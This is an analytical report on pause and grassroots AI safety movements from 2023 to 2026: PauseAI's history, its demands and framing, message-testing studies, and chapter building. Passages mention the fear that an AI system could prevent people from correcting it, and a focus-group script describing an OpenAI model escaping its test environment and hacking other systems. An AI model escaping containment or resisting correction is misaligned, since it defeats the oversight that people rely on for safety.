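# Pause advocacy and grassroots AI safety movements: how they organise, campaign and affect public debate

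## The campaigns and how they grew, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 a small number of citizen groups, most of them in Europe and the United States, have campaigned to stop companies from building more powerful AI systems, either temporarily or permanently. They object to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to build more capable ones. Most of the groups ask for a pause, a temporary and usually international halt to the training of more powerful general systems until developers meet stated safety conditions. Under one San Francisco group's proposal, people would keep using today's systems while researchers moved to narrower applications and safety work (Hindustan Times, *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*).

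The groups campaign mainly because of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed them. They argue that nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control, and that a system with the wrong goal might be able to prevent people from correcting it. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is and how soon it could happen.

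Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a London march, divides the field into safety campaigners, who fear a future catastrophe, and ethics campaigners, who object to harms that AI does now, such as job losses, data centres' use of water and power, and the copying of artists' work. The two camps can agree that companies should slow down, but a halt to new training would leave most of the ethics camp's complaints unresolved, because the systems that cause them would still be running.

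### Chronology

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later Joep Meindertsma, who ran a Dutch software firm, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels that month. Only a handful of people came, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Maxime Fournes, who is now PauseAI's chief executive. New recruits met on a Discord chat server and in weekly group calls, and some began handing out flyers or writing to politicians in their own countries.

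The FLI letter also influenced Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist. She writes in Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* that it showed her an approach nobody was trying. She led the first PauseAI protest in the United States in 2023, according to Shapira in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, and later founded PauseAI US.

PauseAI then timed its protests around what governments and companies were doing. In November 2023 its members stood outside Bletchley Park in England, where the British government was holding the first international AI Safety Summit. On 12 February 2024 (the date in PauseAI's list of protests), they gathered at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, partly because OpenAI had dropped a rule against military uses of its models. On 13 May 2024, ahead of the next summit in Seoul, volunteers protested in thirteen countries according to *Why Protesters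 Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024), or twelve according to PauseAI's own count, reproduced in ReadWrite (2024). The crowds were small, with about 20 people at the London protest, according to ReadWrite.

The second group, Stop AI, grew out of a disagreement about methods. Guido Reichstadter, who had already gone on hunger strike over climate change, met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI. According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), the two bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow. Reichstadter moved to San Francisco in 2024, and they helped to found Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on AGI. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and the arrests that followed led to a trial.

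In February 2025 PauseAI coordinated protests around the Paris summit, including its first in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo. That June about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office over safety commitments that they said the company had broken, and PauseAI held PauseCon, its first training event for organisers. In September Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, then began his own outside DeepMind.

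By the end of 2025, the leadership of both older groups had partly changed. Stop AI expelled Kirchner after he punched another leader, according to that leader. Kirchner disappeared days later and was still missing in July 2026. At PauseAI, a small paid staff under Fournes replaced a leadership team of about twenty volunteers, and Meindertsma became chair of the board.

The marches grew larger in 2026. In February, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new British group, organised a march past AI companies' London offices that drew about 300 people at its peak. About a year earlier, no protest by PauseAI's British chapter had drawn 50 people, and its organiser had run the chapter largely alone, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. In San Francisco, Trazzi's new group Stop the AI Race marched in March and again on 11 July. The San Francisco Chronicle put the July crowd at over 200, rf-news' *San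 Francisco* at about 350, and Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) at about 400.

In April, between those two marches, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted on PauseAI's public Discord server, and that PauseAI condemned the attack.

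In September the heads of several leading AI companies agreed that they should "pace the frontier", and Abdul El-Sayed, a US Senate candidate, backed a pause in development, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). People from outside the AI safety world also began to campaign. In August, climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched the US non-profit Irreplaceable. On 20 October it organised a walkout in 50 US cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development, as KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported.

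Street turnout did not rise with political interest, at least in San Francisco. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office for the October walkout, roughly as many as had attended a September rally outside a technology conference, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. Both events fell on working days and the July march on a Saturday, so the drop from July may reflect the day of the week more than waning support. The London marches allow a slightly fairer comparison. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports "hundreds" at a weekend march by PauseAI UK in November, but that figure is too vague to show whether turnout grew or fell from the more than 300 in February.

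On 2 December, Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Writing about the strike in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) asked whether a movement that warns of an apocalypse is ready for drastic measures.

### Who is who

Two separate organisations use the name "PauseAI". PauseAI Global, which Meindertsma founded, is a federation of chapters that share a name, a mission and rules but run most of their own work. Chapters are formally recognised national or regional units, and beneath them informal local groups meet in individual cities. PauseAI US, headed by Elmore, is outside this structure. PauseAI's website has continued to list her among the leaders of national chapters, but da Rui and Fournes call her organisation "a distinct entity" with its own leadership and approach. In September 2026 *Open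 Thread 451*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described the two organisations as having "recently split acrimoniously". Its author sides with PauseAI Global, so the post is better evidence that the split happened than of who caused it. Elmore still headed PauseAI US in October.

The two organisations still make similar demands. PauseAI US wants a global treaty against smarter-than-human AI until people know how to make it safe, and federal and state safeguards in the meantime, according to *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*. It relies on volunteers who give five to ten hours a week. *Local Group Leader*, a recruitment notice, describes it as active in 20 US cities.

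| Group | Founded | Country | Demand | Main methods | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | May 2023 | Netherlands, with national groups elsewhere | Pause under a binding international treaty | Legal protests, letters to politicians, training | More than 15 national groups and thousands of supporters, by its own count |
| PauseAI US | First protest in 2023 | United States | Pause treaty, plus federal and state safeguards | Local groups, lobbying, petitions, protests | 20 cities |
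| Stop AI | 2024 | United States | Permanent ban on AGI | Civil disobedience | Small; no verified count |
| Stop the AI Race | First march in March 2026 | United States | Each company's chief executive promises to pause if all the others do | Marches and rallies | 200 to 400 at its July 2026 march |
| Pull the Plug | Late 2025 | United Kingdom | Legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches, public assemblies | About 300 at its joint march with PauseAI |
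| ControlAI | 2023 | United Kingdom | No development of superintelligence | Briefings for legislators, template letters | Professional staff |
| FLI | 2014 | United States | Six-month pause, in its 2023 letter | Open letters, policy work | Professional staff |
| Encode | 2020 | United States | AI safeguards in law | Lobbying, phone banks | Professional staff; began as a youth network |
| QuitGPT | Active by July 2026 | United States | Users give up ChatGPT | Consumer boycott | No verified count |

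PauseAI Global, PauseAI US, Stop AI, Stop the AI Race and Pull the Plug rely on volunteers, and the attention they get depends on how many people turn up or write in. ControlAI, FLI and Encode are professional advocacy bodies. They may ask the public to sign or send something, but paid specialists do the central work and could continue without any members. QuitGPT fits neither description well, since a boycott needs many participants but little organisation among them. It is part of the coalition behind the July march in San Francisco, alongside Stop AI and PauseAI.

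None of these groups has a membership on the scale of a trade union or a large environmental charity. PauseAI France, which da Rui and Fournes call their first self-sustaining chapter, has a little over a hundred paying members. The groups also draw on a narrow range of people. Transformer's reporter described the crowd at the San Francisco march in March 2026 as mostly male, nearly all white, and small enough to fit into a couple of commuter train carriages.

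Size figures also come largely from the groups themselves. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026) collected summaries of the main grassroots organisations in November 2026 and warned that most had written their own and that nobody had independently checked the claims. Gates, who founded another grassroots group, Humans in Control, in January 2026, considers the whole field badly underfunded. PauseAI Global, for example, reported in mid-2026 that it had spent under $600,000 since 2023 and had enough money to last until October. Its British chapter marched in November, but that is weak evidence about the central team's finances.

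Volunteer and professional groups sometimes endorse the same statement. FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

### Moyer's four roles

To explain where it stands among these organisations, PauseAI uses a scheme by Bill Moyer, an American movement strategist whose book *Doing Democracy* came out in 2001. Moyer held that a lasting movement needs people in four roles at once, and that it tends to stall when one role is empty or crowds out the others. Da Rui and Fournes apply the roles to AI as follows:

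- The citizen understands the problem and treats concern about it as normal. Science communicators belong here, as do experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose standing makes the concern respectable.
- The change agent organises citizens into a constituency, that is, voters whom politicians can see and count. PauseAI claims this role for itself.
- The reformer works inside institutions, drafting policy and briefing politicians. Da Rui and Fournes name ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California.
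- The rebel works outside institutions and uses open defiance to make the public and politicians face the problem. Da Rui and Fournes assign this role to groups that draw on general anti-AI feeling. Stop AI, whose members break the law openly, would seem to fit it too.

Da Rui and Fournes expect most readers to see PauseAI as a rebel group because it holds protests. They answer that the protests are meant to show politicians how large and serious the constituency is, and that PauseAI keeps the tone mainstream for this reason. They add that if passers-by mistook the group for rebels, it would lose the credibility that a change agent needs.

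The scheme is a practitioner's rule of thumb that hasn't been tested, and da Rui and Fournes themselves call it a "heuristic, not a law". The roles overlap in practice. PauseAI's German chapter, for example, has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, which is reformers' work. This account of the roles also comes from an appeal for donations. In this account, every role must be filled and PauseAI is the only group building the change agent's role across continents, which leads to the conclusion that funders should pay for PauseAI. That does not make the scheme wrong, but the claim that a movement stalls without a change agent needs independent support.

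Moyer's roles do help separate how much a group demands from how it behaves, which people often confuse. ControlAI wants nobody to build superintelligence, and pursues this through polite meetings with legislators. Stop the AI Race asks company heads only for a promise that binds them if every rival makes it too, but at its July march Trazzi led the crowd in swearing at two company heads by name.

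## Choosing the demand and the message

A group that wants AI companies to stop has to decide whom to ask, what the companies should stop doing and what would let them start again. Campaigns differ in these choices.

| Demand | Who would have to act | When the halt would end |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty-based pause (PauseAI) | Governments, including those of the United States and China | When an international agency judges that developers can safely go further |
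| Conditional pause (Stop the AI Race) | The heads of the major AI companies, and governments | The group asks for a temporary halt |
| Permanent ban on AGI (Stop AI) | Companies and governments | Never |
| Prohibition on superintelligence (FLI's statement of October 2025) | Governments, in practice | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Binding citizens' assemblies (Pull the Plug) | A national government, which would have to obey the assembly | Up to the assembly, which might not order a halt |
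| Liability laws or red lines (several groups, as smaller steps) | National parliaments | No general halt |

### The case for each demand and how it can fail

The treaty PauseAI proposes would halt the training of the most capable systems everywhere and create a permanent body to enforce the halt. In its British chapter's version, this body is an international AI safety agency. Any large enough group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system, so countries that expected to miss out on the benefits could bargain for a share. The chapter thinks governments could enforce the treaty because the supply chain for AI chips runs through so few places.

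If everyone obeys a treaty, nobody loses ground to a rival by stopping. But such a treaty needs several conditions to hold at once. Da Rui and Fournes list five: visible public support, agreement among experts and other elites, political will in several major powers, a technical plan that is ready to use, and a movement able to exploit the opening that a sudden event creates. They leave the elite agreement and the technical plan mostly to other organisations. The British chapter's version of the treaty would also give one agency great power. Once researchers had learned to make superhuman AI safe, the agency would control every such system before its release and could use those systems to enforce the treaty.

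Stop the AI Race wants the major AI companies to make a conditional promise that would bind each of them only if its rivals matched it. A chief executive who blames competition for the speed of the work would find it hard to justify refusing. But if one company refuses, all the others are free to carry on. The companies would also have to agree on which of them count as major, what counts as stopping and who checks, since outsiders can't easily see what a company is training in its own data centres. A deal among American companies wouldn't cover Chinese ones. According to the Hindustan Times, the group also wants an international agreement that would.

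A permanent ban leaves companies no safety test to lobby over or claim to have passed. It also turns away people who would accept AGI once it was safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI. The questions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Stop AI starts with less public support than groups calling for a pause.

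In its 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried to keep the support of both audiences by calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Even the statement's supporters describe it differently. FLI's announcement is titled *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, but it quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

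Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence and deliberate, to make decisions about AI that the government must follow. Someone who fears for their job and someone who fears extinction can both support this without agreeing on which danger is worse. But an assembly might well decide against a pause, and its decisions could bind only one country.

Accounts differ on what a small assembly decided at the end of the London march in February 2026. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who had come because of present harms converged on the demand for a pause "of their own accord". A supporter who was there disputes this in a comment on their post, saying that people sat at tables of about eight and shared their worries, that someone then read out a combined list, and that probably nobody changed their mind. The organising groups had agreed on the pause demand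 before the march.

National parliaments could pass narrower measures on their own. PauseAI's British chapter is campaigning for a law that would make developers liable for harm done by their AI, which it considers the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon. Other groups want red lines, meaning bans on particular capabilities or uses. These measures can win support from people who don't fear a catastrophe. In focus groups that the US research firm Engagious ran in July 2026, participants backed six specific measures, including government testing and an emergency off-switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

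The drawback is that companies could obey all of these laws and still train more powerful systems. Liability has a particular weakness, because nobody could claim damages after a disaster that killed everyone. The threat of lawsuits over smaller accidents might still make companies more careful.

### One demand, and the word "pause"

PauseAI treats the pause as a means to an end. Da Rui and Fournes write that they would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared, but that a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one demand that volunteers can remember and defend. In the discussion below their post, PauseAI's leaders add that a precise demand makes the movement harder to hijack, since supporters can tell when a politician or company offers them something else. They contrast this with Occupy Wall Street, where people shared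 a grievance but had no clear demand.

They also expect the movement to be useful even if it never wins a pause. Voters who understand catastrophic risk could support red lines, an international agency or the technical means to verify a later halt. These benefits make the pause easier to defend as a slogan, but an opponent could reasonably ask why PauseAI campaigns for a pause if it would settle for much less.

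One reader, who works with the French AI safety centre CeSIA, agreed with the goal of a treaty but thought there were "much more palatable ways" to present it to policymakers than using the word "pause". At minimum, the reader would accept governments gaining the capacity to pause. PauseAI answered that tailoring the pitch to officials is mostly the job of policy organisations, and that it is happy to defer to them.

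This division of labour works only if officials distinguish between the two, but PauseAI's volunteers also meet politicians themselves, under a name that states the demand. The same reader noticed that FLI's superintelligence statement had attracted far more support than a similar one by PauseAI, and wondered whether groups do better when their names don't reveal their ultimate aim. Fournes attributed the difference to reach, since FLI spent $17 million in 2024, many times what PauseAI had spent since it was founded. Because the budgets differ so much, the comparison can't show how the name affects PauseAI's support.

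Using the word "pause" seems to reduce public support only slightly. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, nine points more than supported an immediate pause. However, the institute campaigns for a pause, and its survey did not measure how officials react to the word.

### "China will win"

Opponents of a pause often say that it would hand the lead to China. AIPI's polling report, *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), summarises their view that premature rules would "cede strategic ground to China". After FLI's 2025 statement, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). It pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence,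 with over $53 billion of investment.

PauseAI replies that it has never asked for a unilateral pause. Da Rui and Fournes also argue that the race is partly self-fulfilling, since American talk of beating China gives China a reason to speed up. They cite signs that China takes the risks seriously:

- In 2024 a Communist Party plenum called for systems to oversee AI safety.
- In 2025 China's AI safety framework added loss of control to the risks it tracks.
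- Leading Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, have signed international statements on catastrophic risk.

This answers the objection to a unilateral pause but leaves open whether China would sign a treaty and keep to it. Scientists' signatures don't bind their government, and da Rui and Fournes themselves mention reports that Beijing is preparing a $295 billion plan for data centres. PauseAI also has little presence where the decision would be made, since it has no organised group in Asia and PauseAI US is a separate organisation.

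One reader gave this as the main reason for not donating. The reader guessed that a treaty would be about three times more likely to go through if American politicians started it than if Australian ones did, but admitted having no evidence for this figure. Australian volunteers replied that smaller countries can put pressure on both powers, and that a proposal from a non-aligned country such as Indonesia or Singapore would look less like surrender to either side. This is plausible, but the volunteers also gave no evidence of how much such pressure would achieve.

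Roussel and colleagues use game theory to work out when a moratorium would serve a state's own interests. In their model, two rival states, one ahead of the other, each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk that someone loses control of a superintelligence, which would be a catastrophe for both. The model sets the value of winning safely at 1 and calls the cost of the catastrophe *C*. The result also depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the loser suffers from losing, and how sure the states are that anyone can build superintelligence at all. There are four possible outcomes:

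- If *C* is very high, both states pause out of self-interest.
- If *C* is low, both race, especially when they are nearly level.
- In some cases between these, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. Diplomacy and inspections could then make the difference.
- In others, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the state behind races to overtake it.

If the United States is ahead, the last outcome is exactly what the objectors predict.

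In a simplified model, a state values a safe win at 1, a joint pause at 0.5 and a catastrophe at −*C*, and it knows that it would win if it cheated. If its leaders put the risk of catastrophe at 15%, cheating is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so the state does better to keep the pause only if *C* is greater than about 2.3. If they put the risk at 5%, cheating is worth 0.95 − 0.05*C*, and *C* has to be greater than 9. A government that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely will therefore cheat unless it thinks one would be extremely bad.

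The treaty thus depends on what leaders in both capitals believe about the risk. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited now, but they think it is growing. They cite open letters and opinion polls as evidence, including American ones, which are a poor guide to what China's leaders think. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with FLI.

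Some conservative men in the Engagious focus groups worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would restrain China. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, which is close to what PauseAI asks for, so a campaign can keep conservative support despite this worry.

### Extinction, jobs or control

Campaigners must also choose a frame, the way a message presents the problem. They can talk about extinction, jobs, the harms AI already does, or who gets to decide. Da Rui and Fournes like to say that a few companies, by racing one another, endanger humanity's freedom and self-determination. They think people across the political spectrum can accept this message, and they want to avoid looking like opponents of technology in general.

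In 2026 PauseAI's chapters ran a joint campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which used worries about employment to start a conversation about catastrophic risk. PauseAI reports that its French chapter held demonstrations in three cities at once, collected over seventy testimonies and, by its own estimate, prompted more than 1,000 emails to decision-makers. *Le Monde* reported on the chapter's survey. PauseAI's figures suggest that the jobs message gets people to act, but they don't measure how many of those people went on to worry about extinction, which was the purpose of the campaign.

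Some supporters think PauseAI now says too little about extinction. The person who disputed the account of the London assembly also complained that PauseAI's speaker at the march never mentioned extinction, and had noticed the same omission in campaigns aimed at British MPs. This supporter, who was thinking of donating, considered the omission a mistake even if it was tactical. The British chapter sees job losses and autonomous weapons as a way to lead people towards the larger risk, because they are easier to picture. An Australian volunteer estimated that about half of new members there care much less about extinction than about other grievances. He said the chapter tries to bring every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

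The Australians' caution makes sense because each frame leads to a different remedy. A politician who hears only about jobs can respond with retraining or unemployment benefits, which do nothing to slow frontier AI.

One difficulty with talking about extinction is that people may agree with the warning and still rank it low. In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, and many named climate change, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

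A campaign that chooses messages by how well they test can also be accused of cynicism. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public for whatever message will turn it against AI. The risk is greatest when the message goes beyond the evidence. A survey by Blue Rose Research (2026) tested a political advertisement claiming that AI would probably eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, replied that mainstream economic research gives no estimate near that figure. A campaign that makes many claims like this risks losing public trust in its warnings about the future.

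### What the message tests found

Few researchers have run randomised experiments on AI-risk messages. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports a survey at a Harvard book talk, notes that there is little work on how audiences change their minds about existential risk. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned people to different messages and measured their support for a pause weeks later. Some large experiments address related questions. For example, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to learn why AI's economic effects have not polarised politics more.

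The strongest evidence on whether to campaign on extinction or present harms comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who, according to the Zurich research initiative DIZH, came from the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. People worried much more about immediate harms than about existential risk, and the catastrophic headlines didn't make them care less about immediate harms. This undercuts the ethics camp's common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. It also suggests that a campaign can mention both without one weakening the other, though worrying about AI is not the same as supporting a halt.

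*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports another randomised experiment, in which 482 of 993 respondents were told that unrestricted AI tools could erode children's quantitative skills. This shifted their beliefs about those skills by 0.43 standard deviations relative to the control group, a sizeable effect for a short text. Their demand for AI tools hardly changed, but their support for collective restrictions rose. If people respond to warnings about frontier AI in the same way, such warnings would help a campaign for rules that apply to everybody more than one, such as QuitGPT, that asks individuals to give up a product. It is very uncertain that they would, because parents have direct experience of schoolwork and nobody has any of superintelligence.

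Outside an experiment, people also hear counterarguments. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed about 570 people, arguments for AI risk shown alone raised the perceived risk by an average of only 1.3%. When counterarguments appeared beside them, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. This account comes from a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, so it deserves little weight.

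A more direct comparison of frames favours jobs and children. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Jobs came first and children also did well, whichever of the three messages people saw. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

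This method ranks messages against one another, but it can't show whether any of them changes a person's mind, or for how long. A message that comes last may still persuade some people. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and communications organisations, go beyond the ranking and conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. The winning theme, jobs, may also have a weakness, because people in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

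Evidence also suggests that the public already fears losing control of AI. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) found this fear in a sample of 330 people chosen to represent the US population. Campaigners may therefore find it easier to raise the fear than to convince people that the danger is likely and urgent.

Describing a real incident may make warnings about catastrophic risks more persuasive. Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions as they listened to a script. The script began with present concerns such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks. In the first round, it supported its claims about those risks with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. This worked fairly well on liberals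 but not on conservatives. In the second round, the script instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figure.

Without random assignment, it is hard to know how much of the change came from the incident, because Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script between the rounds. For example, the new script admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. Still, crediting the incident fits with how experts argue about AI risk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to analyse interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that guests who disagreed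 about extinction mostly differed over forecasts and over what causes what, and seldom over present facts. A documented escape gives listeners a reason to change their forecasts, while another warning from a chief executive does not.

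## Building and funding national chapters

PauseAI wants politicians to hear its demand from their own voters. Da Rui and Fournes recall that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. Campaigners from abroad can't provide that, so the federation needs a group in each country it hopes to influence. It had groups in 17 countries by October 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*.

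### From a first volunteer to a recognised chapter

A group usually begins with one person. In its guide to local organising, PauseAI advises this person to open a chat group on WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal, post the invitation link on PauseAI's Discord server and find a partner to share the work. The organiser then writes a campaign plan, preferably with numerical targets. The targets in a sample plan for an American group are ten articles and letters in local newspapers, plus fifty phone calls and fifty letters from constituents to their members of Congress.

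The organiser looks for volunteers first among friends and colleagues, and asks each of them to do something specific, such as come to a meeting the next evening. Other recruits come from flyer stalls, university courses, trade unions and climate groups. The organiser meets each newcomer one-on-one to learn what they like doing, then offers them a defined role, such as dealing with the local press or planning events. Most of these methods are common to community organising in general.

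PauseAI (2026) later set out rules for formally recognising groups in a Federation Charter dated 26 March. A local group can stay informal, but its founders need approval from the head of the country's chapter or from PauseAI's organising director. Approval gives them access to PauseAI's resources and a place on its website. To become a chapter, a group must show that it can run sustained campaigns, keep a core team together and uphold PauseAI's standards. Chapters get more help from the global team and take on more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

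A chapter also adopts PauseAI's core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. It can add to these but can't contradict them, and every member signs the code. The chapter uses the PauseAI name under a licence that PauseAI Global can revoke. Global also wants to own chapters' web domains and social media accounts so that it could take them back from a chapter that misbehaved, but it hadn't finished arranging this by mid-2026.

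Local groups pass regional media requests to their national chapter, and chapters pass important or national requests to the global communications director. In Germany, one of the chapter's two leaders handles serious press and policy questions and contacts the global organisation about them. The other is the chapter's main lobbyist and deals with politicians.

These are strong powers for a centre that lets chapters decide almost everything else. Da Rui and Fournes mention no case in which Global has revoked a licence. A chapter that lost its licence would lose its name and perhaps its website, but its volunteers could carry on under another name. So the threat is probably more effective against a young chapter, which depends on the name to attract people, than against an established one with its own donors.

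### The German procedure for a new city

PauseAI's German chapter has turned the founding of local groups into a routine:

1. A leader comes forward from among the volunteers, or the chapter finds one through AI safety groups and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.
2. A volunteer who works full time on local groups plans a first event with people in the city.
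3. The same volunteer travels there and helps them hand out flyers and advertise online.
4. The group holds the event.
5. The group joins a monthly call with the other local groups, and the chapter starts tracking its results against a set of indicators.
6. The chapter suggests topics and activities for later meetings. Many groups prefer their own experiments, and the chapter repeats the successful ones elsewhere.
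7. If the leader has to leave, the chapter makes sure that the group survives.

The last step deals with the fact that groups often close when one or two people get busy or move away. Da Rui and Fournes admit that some chapters and local groups ended this way in PauseAI's first years, and they describe the early growth as "a bit of a random walk".

The German procedure makes a city group less dependent on its leader, but the chapter then relies more on the travelling volunteer. A chapter that copies it would need a second person who knows the job, and each person can look after only a limited number of cities. The first event is a poor test of a new group because an experienced outsider did much of the work. A better test would be whether local people can run the third or fourth event alone.

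### Four chapters compared

The French, British, German and Australian chapters are among PauseAI's most developed, and they have grown in different ways. The table relies on self-reports from the chapters and their leaders.

| Chapter | Members | Who does the work | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Over 100 paying members | Staff on the chapter's own payroll, plus volunteers | Ten new local groups between December 2025 and mid-2026; AI safety pledges from candidates in municipal elections; a G7 campaign that other chapters can reuse |
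| Britain | No published count | A director, a deputy director and volunteers | Two international training conferences; an open letter with over 60 politicians' signatures; a joint march in London |
| Germany | No published count | Two co-leads and full-time volunteers | Briefings for members of the Bundestag; a statement signed by 152 professors; the procedure for new cities |
| Australia | No published count; small by its own account | Volunteers, some of whom serve as directors of a non-profit | Meetings with politicians; help for newcomers who want to contact them |

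The French chapter supports itself, but its start would be hard to copy. Fournes, who had worked in deep learning for about ten years, volunteered full-time for PauseAI for two years, mostly on the French chapter. Few countries will have a volunteer with the expertise and savings to do this. A member of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, who knows the chapter well, credits it with influencing the debate on French YouTube, partly by publicly challenging well-known sceptics, which a research centre would have found difficult.

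The French chapter's hundred paying members are a sign of commitment, but they couldn't easily fund an office. Each would have to give about £1,000 a year to cover a budget the size of the British chapter's.

The British chapter has produced some of the federation's most visible work, largely with Global's money. Its director, Joseph Miller, has volunteered since PauseAI's first protest and suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run the chapter. The chapter has built an online platform where volunteers can pick tasks that suit their skills, location and free time, and PauseAI is considering using it across the federation.

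The Australian chapter is the cheapest model. Its volunteers told readers of da Rui and Fournes' post that they would keep working if the global organisation stopped for a time. One had spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician. The chapter now shares sample emails, and an experienced volunteer can accompany a newcomer to their first meeting. A chapter can offer this help at almost no cost, before it has any staff.

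### Organisers who train organisers

PauseAI can't hire enough people to run groups everywhere, so it wants each chapter leader to teach the people around them to do the work, then help the best of them to lead. Da Rui and Fournes trace this method to Ella Baker, who used it to build parts of the American civil rights movement.

Da Rui and Fournes expect growth to compound, but it does so only if chapters train organisers faster than they lose them. Suppose a chapter has 10 organisers and each trains one more in a year. The chapter grows to 16 if four of the 20 then quit, but shrinks to eight if 12 do. They don't give figures for how quickly organisers are trained or quit.

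PauseAI's main training event is a conference called PauseCon. About 60 volunteers came to the first, in London in June 2025, where they learned about organising and technical AI governance, then practised by handing out flyers and holding a protest. One of those volunteers initiated and funded the second, in Brussels in February 2026. About 80 people from 15 countries took part, and the programme ended with a public conference in the European Parliament.

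Within weeks, people who had been in Brussels founded a Belgian chapter and started a project to explore suing governments for negligence over AI risk. The German chapter gained another full-time organiser. These results are promising, though people who travel to Brussels for an AI protest group are already unusually keen, and some would have started something anyway. PauseAI's first team retreat, by contrast, had no clear results, and the group's leaders say they now decide beforehand what an event should achieve.

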